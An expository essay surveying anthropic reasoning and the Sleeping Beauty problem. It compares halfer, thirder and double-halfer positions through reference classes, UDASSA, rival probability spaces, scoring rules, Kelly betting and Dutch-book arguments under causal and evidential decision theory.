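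Suppose that before accounting for her birth, Alice considered every value of f from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that Wales is the larger country was then 1/2. Weighting each value by f makes her probability density 2f, so the probability that Wales is larger becomes the area under that density from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 − 1/4, or 3/4. Alice is wrong about Wales, and someone born in Monaco who reasoned the same way would be 3/4 confident that Monaco has more people than the USA. Brewer and colleagues answer that any statistical method can mislead someone with unusual data. They say the same about the last human alive, who they think is right to lower her estimate of how many people came before.

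The extra term removes most of the presumption. If Alice starts with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude and uses only Neal's term, she can infer from her own existence that life almost certainly arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. If she uses both terms, she can rule out only fractions so low that there would probably be no observers. But the Doomsday shift returns, because the sampling term for a person of known birth rank is 1 divided by the number of humans.

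The paper's most ambitious claim is that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. Suppose we draw Alice from the United Kingdom and North America instead. The product is now proportional to the Welsh fraction of this larger population, which equals the British fraction of it multiplied by the Welsh fraction of Britain. Alice's evidence bears on both fractions, and it affects the Welsh fraction of Britain in the same way as before. If the class is too small, for instance only Alice, the second term becomes 1 and we get Neal's method again.

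This works when the factor that a larger class introduces is independent of the question. Brewer and colleagues give a correction for cases in which it isn't. Beauty's case is one of these, because the coin affects what share of all human wakings are hers. If the class is her own wakings, tails doubles the first term and halves the second, so heads gets 1/2. If the class is all human wakings, tails still doubles the first term but barely changes the second, so heads gets about 1/3. Both classes contain every waking that the question is about. The method can therefore support either a halfer or a thirder, depending on the choice of class.

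### Weighting by simplicity

A more radical proposal drops the assumption that observers within a world count equally. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it, but it still has followers. It is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution makes precise the idea that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Roughly, you write each hypothesis as the shortest computer program that generates it, and halve its weight for every additional binary digit in the program. UDASSA applies this to hypotheses about who you are. On the usual reading, part of the program describes a world and the rest picks out an observer in it.

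Suppose the heads and tails worlds of the incubator take equally long programs to describe, but pointing to the person in Room 2 takes one more bit than pointing to the person in Room 1. The weights for heads-and-Room-1, tails-and-Room-1 and tails-and-Room-2 are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1/2. The probability of heads is 2/5, and it rises to 1/2 when you learn that you are in Room 1.

This measure is attractive because large numbers of observers no longer dominate. If each further room takes one more binary digit to specify, even an infinite row of people has only twice the weight of the first person. A presumptuous philosopher who weighted observers this way could handle infinite populations, and would favour an infinite row over a single person by only two to one.

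UDASSA has serious drawbacks, however. The people in Rooms 1 and 2 are equally real and have the same evidence, so it is hard to see why either should think it twice as likely that they are in Room 1. The figures also depend on the programming language, since another language might have a shorter name for Room 2. It is also unclear whether the shortest program would work by pointing to a room. It might instead pick a person at random from everyone in the world, which would bring back something like SSA. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so users of UDASSA mostly have to guess what it implies, which makes it tempting to guess the answer they already wanted.

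### Whether any measure is forced

Some puzzles do seem to have only one defensible answer. Bostrom notes that if the prisoners in the dungeon all have the same credence that their cells are blue, only a credence of 0.9 protects them from bets that are certain to lose them money as a group. The cases with beards and with the Prince also rule out some reference classes. But these arguments don't rule out either SIA or SSA with a broad reference class, which lead to opposite conclusions about Doomsday.

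Neal and Brewer and colleagues come closest to showing that no choice is needed, because they set out to use only the ordinary rules of probability. But they apply those rules to the same memories and disagree about whether to include one factor. Neal leaves out the information that the memories are his own, while Brewer and colleagues represent it as a random draw. Both treatments are coherent, and the laws of probability don't determine which proposition a person should condition on, so by the test for a hidden choice, both methods contain one.

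Bostrom would reply that ordinary reasoning involves choices too, since people have to start from some prior. This is a fair point, and it means that choosing SSA or SIA is not irrational. But people who start with different opinions about whether a coin is biased can usually settle the matter by tossing it enough times, whereas a halfer and a thirder will still disagree no matter how often they repeat Beauty's experiment.

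## Separating the events that one question runs together

In *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, Groisman (2008) uses only ordinary probability theory to argue that 1/2 and 1/3 are both correct, as answers to different questions. If so, nobody needs to choose a measure.

### The coloured balls

Groisman starts from the idea that "the coin landed heads" doesn't fully describe an event unless one also specifies the set-up, meaning the procedure that produces the outcome. In the tossing set-up, someone tosses a fair coin, and the event is that it lands heads. In the waking set-up, the researchers wake Beauty, and the event is that this waking follows heads, which makes it a "heads waking". We tend to confuse the two events because a heads waking happens only if the coin has landed heads.

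To keep psychology out of the problem, he replaces Beauty with a machine that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine puts one green ball in a box, and if it lands tails, it puts in two red ones. After 1,000 tosses the box holds about 500 green balls and 1,000 red ones. The probability that the machine adds a green ball on any one toss is 1/2, while the probability that a ball picked at random from the box is green is 1/3. These figures are consistent. A green ball goes in exactly when the coin lands heads, but it doesn't follow that the coin lands heads a third of the time because a third of the balls are green.

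Beauty's wakings correspond to the balls. Groisman thinks she can be 1/2 confident that the coin landed heads under the tossing set-up and 1/3 confident that this is a heads waking, without having changed her mind since Sunday. He thinks the researchers are asking about the waking set-up, so she should answer 1/3. He makes that answer more appealing with a version that begins on New Year's Eve, in which the researchers wake her on one day of the year if the coin lands heads and on all 365 if it lands tails. The answer under the waking set-up is then 1/366, and he thinks 1/2 would be much harder to defend.

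### Two probability spaces

A probability space consists of a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs, and a rule that assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of those outcomes. Each of Groisman's set-ups has its own probability space.

The tossing space has two outcomes, heads and tails, with a probability of 1/2 each. Beauty wakes at least once in either case, so that event has a probability of 1, and learning of it changes nothing:

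P(heads | she wakes at least once) = (1/2) / 1 = 1/2

Holmes (2023), in *On the sleeping beauty “paradox”*, accepts only this space, because the toss is the only random thing in the experiment. He lists all twelve conditional probabilities in it, and each is 0, 1/2 or 1. He concludes that 1/3 is not the probability of anything in the experiment as described, and that "when she is woken up, it is Tuesday" is not an event.

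The waking space pairs each face of the coin with each day. Before we take account of Beauty's being awake, the four pairs have a probability of 1/4 each. Her being awake rules out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves a total of 3/4:

P(heads | she is awake today) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

Piva and Ruffolo (2024), in *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem*, construct the two spaces by the same method and find both mathematically sound. *Sleeping Beauty and Markov chains* (2025) connects them through a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. We can picture a long series of experiments as a chain with one state for each kind of waking. From tails-and-Monday it always moves to tails-and-Tuesday. From either of the other two states, a new toss sends it to heads-and-Monday or tails-and-Monday with equal probability. In the long run the chain spends a third of its steps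 in each state, so 1/3 is the frequency of heads-and-Monday among wakings. Half the tosses still land heads, and 1/2 is the probability of heads in the space on which the chain is defined.

None of this determines which space Beauty should use. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) treats that as a problem of choosing a probability for an observer who is unsure of her location. It points out that we can't expect to derive this probability from the coin's objective probability using the axioms alone. Further principles are needed, and both a halfer measure and a thirder measure are available.

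### Which question the researchers are asking

The ball machine has not ended the argument between halfers and thirders, which suggests that they are not just talking past each other. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, a defence of the halfer position, praises Groisman's illustration and accepts both of its answers. But Zhang disagrees with Groisman about Beauty, holding that her question is more like the one about putting a green ball in. Picking balls out is a second experiment, with 150 trials where the first had 100. A 2024 forum post, *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, describes the same reaction among readers, who accept both answers and then say that their own side is answering the real question.

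Groisman makes the waking question more concrete by supposing that the experimenter wrote the result of the toss on a piece of paper. Beauty is then asked how likely it is that "Heads" is now written on the paper. But a halfer will still answer 1/2 and a thirder 1/3, for the same reasons as before, so the proposed dissolution fails the test of agreement.

The balls in the full box also differ from Beauty's wakings because they come from many tosses, so a green ball may have gone in on the tenth toss even if the ball I pick is red. Beauty's experiment has only one toss, and she knows that it landed heads if and only if this is a heads waking. Winkler's objection about equivalent events therefore applies if she gives those two statements different credences.

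Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, defends a split of this kind, arguing that Beauty should have a credence of 1/2 that the coin landed heads but 1/3 that it landed heads and today is Monday. To allow this, he denies that a proposition about the world is just a special kind of proposition about one's place in it. He may be right, but this is a controversial claim about belief, and Groisman had promised to use only basic probability theory.

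*Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough* objects that picking a ball adds a random draw that Beauty's experiment may not contain. If the machine tosses once and then picks one ball, the ball is green with probability 1/2. A thirder will say that the machine should pick twice after tails because Beauty wakes twice, so the disagreement remains. According to the post, the camps disagree about whether to treat "this awakening" as a random sample from three possible wakings or from the two results of the toss.

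However, I can be uncertain without a lottery. Nobody drew lots to decide which prisoner in Bostrom's dungeon you would be, but you should still be 0.9 confident that your cell is blue, so the absence of a physical draw doesn't refute the thirder. The dungeon doesn't support 1/3 either, because its number of prisoners is fixed.

*The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, a post from the following month, argues that the waking space is not a legitimate probability space for this experiment. Outcomes in a probability space must exclude one another, but after tails the Monday and Tuesday wakings both happen. The post supports this with simulations in which the real experiment always produces tails-and-Tuesday straight after tails-and-Monday, whereas random draws from the three kinds of waking come in any order. This is correct, but a thirder is only describing Beauty's uncertainty about one waking and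 doesn't have to claim that successive wakings are independent.

The same disagreement appears in the comments on *Semantic Disagreement of Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Ape in the coat, 2024). A commenter, JBlack, points out that the outcomes can be states of the world at a time, and no such state is both Monday and Tuesday. Ape in the coat replies that a sample space of that kind describes a different experiment, and accepts that if the researchers were certain to wake you on both days and erase your memory in between, you could have no coherent probability that today is Monday. This consequence seems unacceptable, because you would be unsure what day it was and would learn something if a nurse told you.

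### Grumpy's telephone

Piva and Ruffolo construct both spaces but don't think Beauty may use either. They add a character called Grumpy, who knows the rules and waits in a separate room with a telephone. Whenever the researchers wake Beauty, she calls to tell him. At the end of Monday, the researchers erase his memory of the day. Until the telephone rings, Grumpy considers the four combinations of coin and day equally likely. A call rules out heads-and-Tuesday, so his credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

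He and Beauty now have the same information. By Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, two people who start with the same prior probabilities must have equal credences if those credences are common knowledge between them. Piva and Ruffolo conclude that Beauty's credence is also 1/3. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) makes a similar argument using a prince who may or may not meet Beauty.

The theorem proves less here than it seems to, because it requires a shared prior, and Grumpy's prior gives heads-and-Tuesday a probability of 1/4. A halfer can deny that Beauty ever had such a prior, since she is never awake on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. If she did have it, she would reach 1/3 as soon as she woke, without calling anyone. But the halfer must still explain why two people on the telephone give different answers when neither can name anything they know that the other doesn't. Neal's Prince,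 who is awake on both days, raises the same problem.

Darren Bradley, a follower of the halfer David Lewis, raises a related objection. Beauty can find out by waking that heads-and-Tuesday is false, but Bradley argues that she can't update on this because she could never find out that it is true. Ackermans answers with another example. You know that it is June but have no idea of the date. Someone tosses a coin and hides the result. If it landed heads and today is not 1 June, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds later you are alive. Of the 60 equally likely combinations of coin and date, 31 remain, and only one of them includes heads, so your confidence in heads should be 1/31. Your survival is strong evidence even though you could not have noticed your own death.

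This shows that any general ban on updating in such cases is wrong. But you were awake during the five seconds and had a credence to revise, while Beauty has no earlier moment on the same day when she held one, unless she dreams, as in Ackermans's own argument.

### What Beauty should believe on Monday

Elga's full derivation of 1/3 has three steps. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: H1 (heads and Monday), T1 (tails and Monday) and T2 (tails and Tuesday).

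1. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day. So P(T1) = P(T2).
2. The researchers could put off the toss until Monday night. Elga holds that this should make no difference to her credence on waking, so we may suppose that they do. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be considering a fair coin that nobody had yet tossed, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So P(H1) = P(T1).
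3. The three probabilities are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

David Lewis accepts the first step but not the second, which is why his Beauty raises her probability for heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Double halfers agree with Elga that it should then be 1/2, but they don't reach that value by rescaling. *Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre 2024) describes one rule that double halfers use. Beauty first updates her probabilities for the possible worlds, using only information that bears on which world is actual. She then divides each world's probability among the places she might be in it. "It is Monday" rules out neither heads nor tails, so heads stays at 1/2 and all of the tails probability moves to Monday.

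These answers are a good test of whether the camps are merely counting different things. Each toss leads to exactly one Monday waking, so counting tosses and counting wakings both give 1/2. A 2023 post, *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, simulates 100,000 experiments in which Beauty knows that it is Monday, and the coin lands heads in 49.96% of them. Groisman's distinction therefore explains why thirders and double halfers agree here, but it can't explain Lewis's 2/3, which neither count produces. Lewis's answer becomes more extreme with more wakings. In the New Year's Eve version, if the single heads waking always falls on 1 January, his view implies that Beauty should be 365/366 confident of heads when she learns that it is 1 January.

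Zhang defends the 2/3 by attacking Elga's second step, developing a criticism by Marc Burock. If the toss comes on Monday night, then learning that it is Monday also tells Beauty that nobody has tossed the coin yet. She couldn't learn this in the original experiment, where the toss came on Sunday. Zhang therefore keeps the toss on Sunday and calculates 2/3 from probabilities of 1/2 for H1 and 1/4 for T1, but a thirder would not accept those starting probabilities.

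Burock's distinction also makes Beauty's answer depend, oddly, on when the coin is tossed. Suppose that if the toss is on Monday night, her credence in heads should be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday. If she updates in the ordinary way and considers the two tails wakings equally likely, her credence must have been 1/3 when she woke. She would then be a thirder if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night and a halfer if they toss it on Sunday, though the timing does not affect anything she experiences.

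Zhang also compares thirders to the mathematician d'Alembert, who thought the probability of getting at least one head in two tosses was 2/3. He reasoned that the game ends if the first toss lands heads, which leaves three cases (heads, tails-heads and tails-tails), and he treated them as equally likely. The true figure is 3/4, because the first case has a probability of 1/2. The comparison would count against thirders if Beauty's two tails wakings were alternatives, like tails-heads and tails-tails. But both wakings happen if the coin lands tails, and halfers and thirders disagree about whether the two should share the probability of tails.

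### The toggled experiment

Button and colleagues offer an argument against halfers that doesn't rely on an untossed coin. In their "Toggled" version, the researchers toss a fair coin twice. If the first toss lands tails, they wake Beauty on both days. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday if the second toss is heads and on Tuesday if it is tails. A halfer should presumably say that when Beauty wakes, her credence that the first toss landed heads should be 1/2, because the second toss only determines the day of her single waking after heads.

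Now suppose the researchers tell her what day it is whenever she wakes. If it is Monday, she can rule out heads-then-tails, which had a probability of 1/4 on Sunday. This leaves 1/4 for heads-then-heads and 1/2 for tails, so her credence that the first toss landed heads should be 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if it is Tuesday. Button and colleagues then apply what they call the epistemological sure-thing principle, which is that if you would have the same credence in something whether you learned that C is true or false, you should already have that credence. It is either Monday or not, so Beauty's credence should be 1/3 before anyone tells her the day. *A challenge for halfers* (Dorr 2005) makes an earlier argument of this kind and calls it "absurdly irrational" to stay at 1/2 when you know that opening your eyes will justify a lower credence.

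The three camps' credences in heads are as follows.

| | Original, on waking | Original, told it is Monday | Toggled, on waking | Toggled, told the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Follower of Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The double halfer's figures make sense as a count of tosses. In 100 toggled experiments, about 75 include a Monday waking and about 75 include a Tuesday waking, and the first toss lands heads in 25 of each group. The fraction of heads is 1/3 in each group but 1/2 overall, because the 50 tails experiments belong to both groups. Zhang makes this point about a similar argument by Michael Titelbaum, in which a friend shows Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, with a die deciding the order. Given only that she sees red at some point, her credence in heads should be 1/3, and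 likewise for blue. But each colour has a 3/4 chance of appearing during the experiment, so the two events are not exclusive, and we can't conclude that her credence was 1/3 all along.

This is a good answer if Beauty is asking whether her experiment includes a Monday waking. But she wants to know whether *today* is Monday, and today can't be both Monday and Tuesday. The double halfer must either reject the sure-thing principle for thoughts about today or deny that such thoughts have probabilities.

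A follower of Lewis can be a halfer without violating the principle, although Button and colleagues think every halfer has to violate it. If she gives each of the four possible wakings a probability of 1/4 and updates in the ordinary way, her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she learns the day. But she then has to hold that waking on Monday is no evidence for tails, even though tails guarantees a Monday waking and heads gives it only an even chance.

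Button and colleagues' other argument uses 40,000 coins and wakes Beauty on both days. The researchers toss each coin twice. If the first toss lands heads, a screen shows the coin's number on the day when Beauty would have stayed asleep in the toggled experiment. About 10,000 numbers appear each day, and of the 30,000 or so coins whose numbers don't appear, about 10,000 landed heads on the first toss. Beauty looks for a number that the researchers picked at random on Sunday and doesn't see it, so she should be about 1/3 confident that this coin landed heads on the first toss. The argument concerns what she sees at one moment, so a halfer can't object that it counts her twice.

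The double halfers' two-step rule gives strange results here. With one coin, it gives her a credence in heads of 1/2 when no number appears. With a second coin, it gives 3/7 when neither number appears and 1/3 when only the second coin's number does, even though the coins are unrelated.

A halfer who doesn't use that rule can accept 1/3 for the screen and still resist the comparison with the toggled experiment. Beauty might have seen the number, so she learns something from its absence, whereas she could never have noticed that she was asleep. Button and colleagues reply that this difference depends on how we describe the experiment, since we could equally say that it ends early, or starts late, on any day when Beauty learns that the coin landed heads. But redescribing the experiment doesn't change what she could have noticed. A halfer can therefore keep the objection, provided there is some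 reason why what she could have noticed should matter to her, given Ackermans's example of surviving the five seconds in June.

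## Replacing credence with bets and scores

When the researchers ask Beauty for her credence in heads, she could ask how they will score her answer. On this proposal, halfers and thirders disagree only because nobody has specified what depends on Beauty's answer. Once the researchers explain the scoring, she can work out the best answer on Sunday, knowing only that the coin is fair, and give it whenever she wakes, without ever having to divide her confidence among possible wakings.

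### Scoring the answer

Suppose Beauty has to guess heads or tails each time she wakes, and gets a dollar for every correct guess. If she always guesses heads, she gets $1 when the coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, an average of $0.50. If she always guesses tails, she gets nothing when it lands heads and $2 when it lands tails, an average of $1. So she should guess tails. If the researchers pay only for Monday's guess, each plan averages $0.50 and she has no reason to prefer either. Halfers and thirders agree on these calculations.

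The researchers can also ask Beauty for a number, x, as her credence in heads. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, her penalty in bits is −log₂ x if the coin landed heads and −log₂(1 − x) if it landed tails. An answer of 1/2 gets a penalty of one bit either way, while a confident answer gets a small penalty if it is right and a large one if it is wrong. If Beauty is scored at every waking, she receives the penalty for tails twice.

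| Answer | Total if heads | Total if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.585 | 1.170 | 1.377 |

No other answer does better than 1/3. The average penalty is

L(x) = −½ log₂ x − log₂(1 − x)

where the second term has lost its ½ because Beauty pays it twice. The slope of L is zero when 1/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), so 1 − x = 2x, and x = 1/3.

If the researchers instead average the penalties within each experiment, the two tails penalties count as one, and the second term's coefficient returns to ½. The best answer is then 1/2, which has an expected penalty of 1 bit, compared with about 1.085 bits for 1/3.

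More generally, if the penalty after tails counts w times, the best answer is 1/(1 + w). Adding the penalties makes w equal to 2, so the best answer is 1/3, and averaging them makes w equal to 1, so the best answer is 1/2. If the researchers counted only half the usual penalty after tails, Beauty should answer 2/3. By choosing w, they can make any answer between 0 and 1 the best one, excluding 0 and 1 themselves.

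Logarithms matter to anyone who wants their wealth to grow. Suppose Beauty must divide all her money between bets on heads and bets on tails each time she wakes, and a winning bet pays back double. She can't remember whether she has already played, but she can still choose what fraction to put on each side. If she always puts a third on heads, her money shrinks to 2/3 of its original amount if the coin lands heads and grows to 16/9 if it lands tails. If she splits it equally, she breaks even. The Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising the growth rate of wealth, recommends putting a third on heads. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) finds that if Beauty follows this criterion, she makes the same bets whether she plans them beforehand or chooses them on waking, and nobody can offer her a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

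### Accuracy with no money at stake

An obvious complaint is that Beauty might just want to be right. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, treat accuracy as a goal in itself and measure it with the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). If a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, a credence of 1/2 in heads has an expected inaccuracy of 1/4, while a credence of 2/3 has the lowest possible expected inaccuracy, 2/9.

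The Brier score and the logarithmic rule are both proper scoring rules, meaning that they give people no incentive to report a credence they don't hold. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If we penalised the absolute difference between credence and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who thought rain 80% likely would get the best expected score by announcing that it was certain.

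For Beauty, the Brier score gives the same pair of answers as the logarithmic penalty. If we add the inaccuracies of her wakings, the thirder's answer minimises the expected total, which is 1/3, compared with 3/8 for an answer of 1/2. If we average them within the experiment, the halfer's answer minimises the expected average, which is 1/4, compared with 5/18 for an answer of 1/3.

Kierland and Monton think both goals are permissible. One might defend adding up inaccuracies by saying that Beauty should want all her opinions to be accurate, and she has two after tails. Someone who prefers averaging might say that she should care only about her present opinion. She doesn't know which waking this is, so her best guess at that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over the wakings she might be having.

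The argument for averaging is weaker than it looks. To estimate the inaccuracy of her present opinion, Beauty must weight each waking by how likely it is to be the present one. Averaging within the experiment weights the heads waking at 1/2 and each tails waking at 1/4, as a halfer would. A thirder who cares only about her present opinion will weight each waking at 1/3 and find that 1/3 is the most accurate answer.

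Even the word "average" is ambiguous. A 2025 forum post called *Sleeping Beauty* considers a pair of experiments, one that lands heads and one that lands tails, with three wakings between them. We could average all three scores, or average the scores within each experiment and then average the two results. Over many experiments, the first method favours 1/3 and the second favours 1/2.

Kierland and Monton don't allow a free choice in every case. If God creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth when the coin lands tails, they think she should answer 1/2, because the accuracy of someone else's beliefs is not her concern. If each copy would suffer pain in proportion to her inaccuracy, a Beauty who wanted to minimize the pain in the world would have an ethical reason to get herself to believe 1/3, but they see this as a conflict between ethics and accuracy. They also note that once Beauty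 learns it is Monday, adding and averaging both give 1/2.

Kim, in *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* (2022), argues that halfers fail even by the standard of average accuracy. Kim scores all three of Beauty's credences, in heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday, against the chances on the day she wakes. Suppose the toss comes on Monday night. A halfer with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has an expected inaccuracy of 5/8 if today is Monday and 7/8 if it is Tuesday. Someone with credences of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 would have 19/32 and 27/32, which is lower on both days. No rival beats the thirder on both days. Followers of Lewis will object that this scoring assumes the chance of heads should guide Beauty on Monday, which Lewis denied. Double halfers accept that assumption, so the argument is harder for them to answer.

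Kim also finds that minimising expected total inaccuracy causes problems for both halfers and thirders. A halfer who wakes with a credence of 1/2 in heads and follows this rule should move to 1/3. A thirder who follows it should move from 1/3 to 1/5, then to 1/9, and so on towards 0, because she counts the extra tails waking again at each step. Kierland and Monton get a stable answer because they weight heads and tails by the coin's chances, which stay at 1/2 whatever Beauty believes.

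### A guaranteed loss for halfers

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers individually acceptable but that together lose her money whatever happens. Many philosophers take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrational credences. Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) gives a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty an even bet of £15 on tails. At each waking, he offers her an even bet of £10 on heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout, she considers every bet fair.

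| | Sunday's bet | Monday's bet | Tuesday's bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | none | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

A thirder would accept the waking bets only if they paid at least £20 for a £10 stake, and at those odds the bookie could not guarantee a profit.

The bookie must not know anything that Beauty doesn't, since anyone can lose money to a person with inside information. Hitchcock therefore has the bookie sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty. This condition defeats a simple attempt to use the same trick against thirders. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty bets £15 on heads at even odds, and that on Monday she accepts a bet that loses £20 on heads and wins £10 on tails, which a thirder considers fair. She loses £5 either way, but only if the bookie stays away on Tuesday. If she knew he would stay away then, she could infer from his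 arrival that it was Monday, and she would refuse the bet.

### Causal and evidential betting

Whether a halfer would accept Hitchcock's waking bets depends on how she makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice will cause. Under evidential decision theory, she can also consider what her choice indicates about other things, including her choices at other wakings. Winkler illustrates the difference with identical twins who have always acted alike and now face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Twins who follow evidential decision theory stay loyal, because each expects the other to do the same, while twins who follow causal decision theory betray each other.

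Beauty's choices at her different wakings are like the twins' choices. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she expects that if she accepts a £10 bet on heads now, she accepts it at every waking. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, she values this at ½(£10) + ½(−£20) = −£5, and refuses. If she is a causal decision theorist, she counts only today's bet, because her choice has no effect on any other day's. She values it at ½(£10) + ½(−£10) = 0, so a penny would persuade her to accept, and Hitchcock's trick therefore works on the causal halfer but not the evidential one.

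A different set of bets guarantees a loss for an evidential thirder. On Sunday she makes an even bet of £15 on heads. At each waking, she takes a bet that loses £20 on heads and wins £5 on tails. She values the waking bet at ⅓(−£20) + ⅔(£10) = 0, because she expects to win it twice after tails. She loses £5 in total whether the coin lands heads or tails. A causal thirder would refuse the waking bet.

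The dollar guesses show the same pattern. The table gives the values Beauty would calculate on waking, first for guessing heads and then for guessing tails. The causal figures include only what the present guess can earn.

| | Paid for every correct guess | Paid for Monday's guess only |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made on Sunday | $0.50, $1.00 | $0.50, $0.50 |
| Causal halfer | $0.50, $0.50 | $0.50, $0.25 |
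| Causal thirder | $0.33, $0.67 | $0.33, $0.33 |
| Evidential halfer | $0.50, $1.00 | $0.50, $0.50 |
| Evidential thirder | $0.33, $1.33 | $0.33, $0.67 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer always value the two guesses in the same proportion as they would when planning on Sunday, but the causal halfer and the evidential thirder don't. So paying once per experiment doesn't favour a credence of 1/2. For example, if the researchers pay only for Monday's guess, a causal halfer prefers to guess heads when she wakes, even though she was indifferent between heads and tails on Sunday.

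The philosopher Briggs argued in 2010 that causal decision theorists should therefore be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Winkler thinks the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer refuted this by constructing a variant in which an evidential decision theorist is sure to lose money whether she is a halfer or a thirder. Conitzer's argument itself assumes that Beauty can infer from her choice what she would do at wakings where her information is different but symmetrical, such as when she sees a black wall instead of a white one.

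Briggs's pairing explains why bets don't settle the original problem, even if it fails in Conitzer's variant. The same betting behaviour can come from a credence of 1/3 and one theory of choice, or from 1/2 and another. Conitzer also showed that a thirder plays well in every game where the payoffs from separate wakings add up, but according to Winkler, Conitzer doesn't think this settles the matter. Zhang, who defends 1/2, argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

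The same uncertainty affects the choice of a rule for updating one's beliefs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a deal that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, but is cancelled and refunded if it is Monday after tails. If Beauty's credence is 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails wakings, she should pay up to about 67 cents for the deal, because the refund halves her expected loss. Choosing an updating rule would resemble this deal if her choice made no difference at one of the tails wakings. But she can expect to follow the same rule on both days, and Tuesday's rule matters, so Schwarz thinks the answer may depend on whether we judge the choice causally or evidentially. Ackermans reports that Schwarz defends Lewis's version of the halfer position by maximising average expected accuracy, and objects that this defence doesn't work for the versions of the experiment that Elga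 and Lewis discussed.

### When a bet is a poor guide to belief

In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb accept that Beauty should bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3, but deny that her credence should be 1/3. In one of their examples, someone tosses a fair coin and offers you a bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but all of it is perfectly forged if the coin landed heads. You should refuse the bet at any odds, since you can only lose real money or win fake money. But your credence in heads should still be 1/2.

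Their second example is closer to Beauty's. If the coin lands tails, you get two real offers of an even bet on heads. If it lands heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, in an order you don't know. Any given offer is equally likely to be the first real one after tails, the second real one after tails, the real one after heads or the hallucination. For a stake of £10, the expected value of accepting is

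¼(−£10) + ¼(−£10) + ¼(£10) + ¼(0) = −£2.50

so you should refuse, again with a credence of 1/2. Replace the hallucination with sleep, add amnesia, and you have Beauty's experiment. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that credences shouldn't guide bets when the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome and the person betting can't tell.

They are right that a bet can be a bad one for reasons unrelated to one's confidence in the outcome, so a Dutch book alone can't prove that Beauty's credence should be 1/3. But the comparison with hallucination may help the thirder. A hallucinated bet costs nothing, so you should bet as if the offer were real. Of the four possibilities, three involve real offers and one of those three follows heads, so your credence in heads, given that this offer is real, is 1/3. If you learned that it was real, your credence in heads would be 1/3. When Beauty wakes, she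 knows that her offer is real. A halfer can reply that Beauty, unlike the person hallucinating, has nothing to rule out, which returns us to the old argument about whether waking is evidence.

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing but have other worries about Hitchcock's argument, so they construct a new Dutch book. It works against a halfer whose credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. For example, she might make an even bet of £15 on tails on Sunday and then, after learning that it is Monday, accept a bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails. She loses £5 either way. Each bet happens only once, so it doesn't matter whether she reasons causally or evidentially. But a double halfer would refuse the second bet, because her credence stays at 1/2.

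One could also deny that losing money this way is irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* rejects Bradley and Leitgeb's separation of bets from beliefs, but argues that a halfer may be open to a Dutch book without being irrational. Similarly, each of the causal twins makes the choice their theory recommends, and together they do badly. Winkler grants that Beauty could plan her bets in advance whatever her credences are, but thinks credences should be reliable guides to betting. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that when the problem is represented correctly, the thirder meets the standard requirements of rationality, which would explain why nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

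### What a payoff leaves open

Descriptions of bets can be as ambiguous as questions about probability. "Beauty gets a dollar if her guess is right" leaves open whether she can win twice, and "The bet counts once" leaves open which waking's guess counts. But the researchers can remove the ambiguity with one sentence, and halfers and thirders will then agree about which plan earns the most. Clarifying the question about probability, as Groisman tried to do, doesn't reduce their disagreement.

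So the proposal passes the test of agreement wherever the payoffs are known. It also explains why there seemed to be a single question. Kierland and Monton point out that if someone has two opinions about a coin whichever way it lands, adding and averaging recommend the same credence. They recommend different credences only when the number of opinions depends on the outcome, which rarely happens outside thought experiments.

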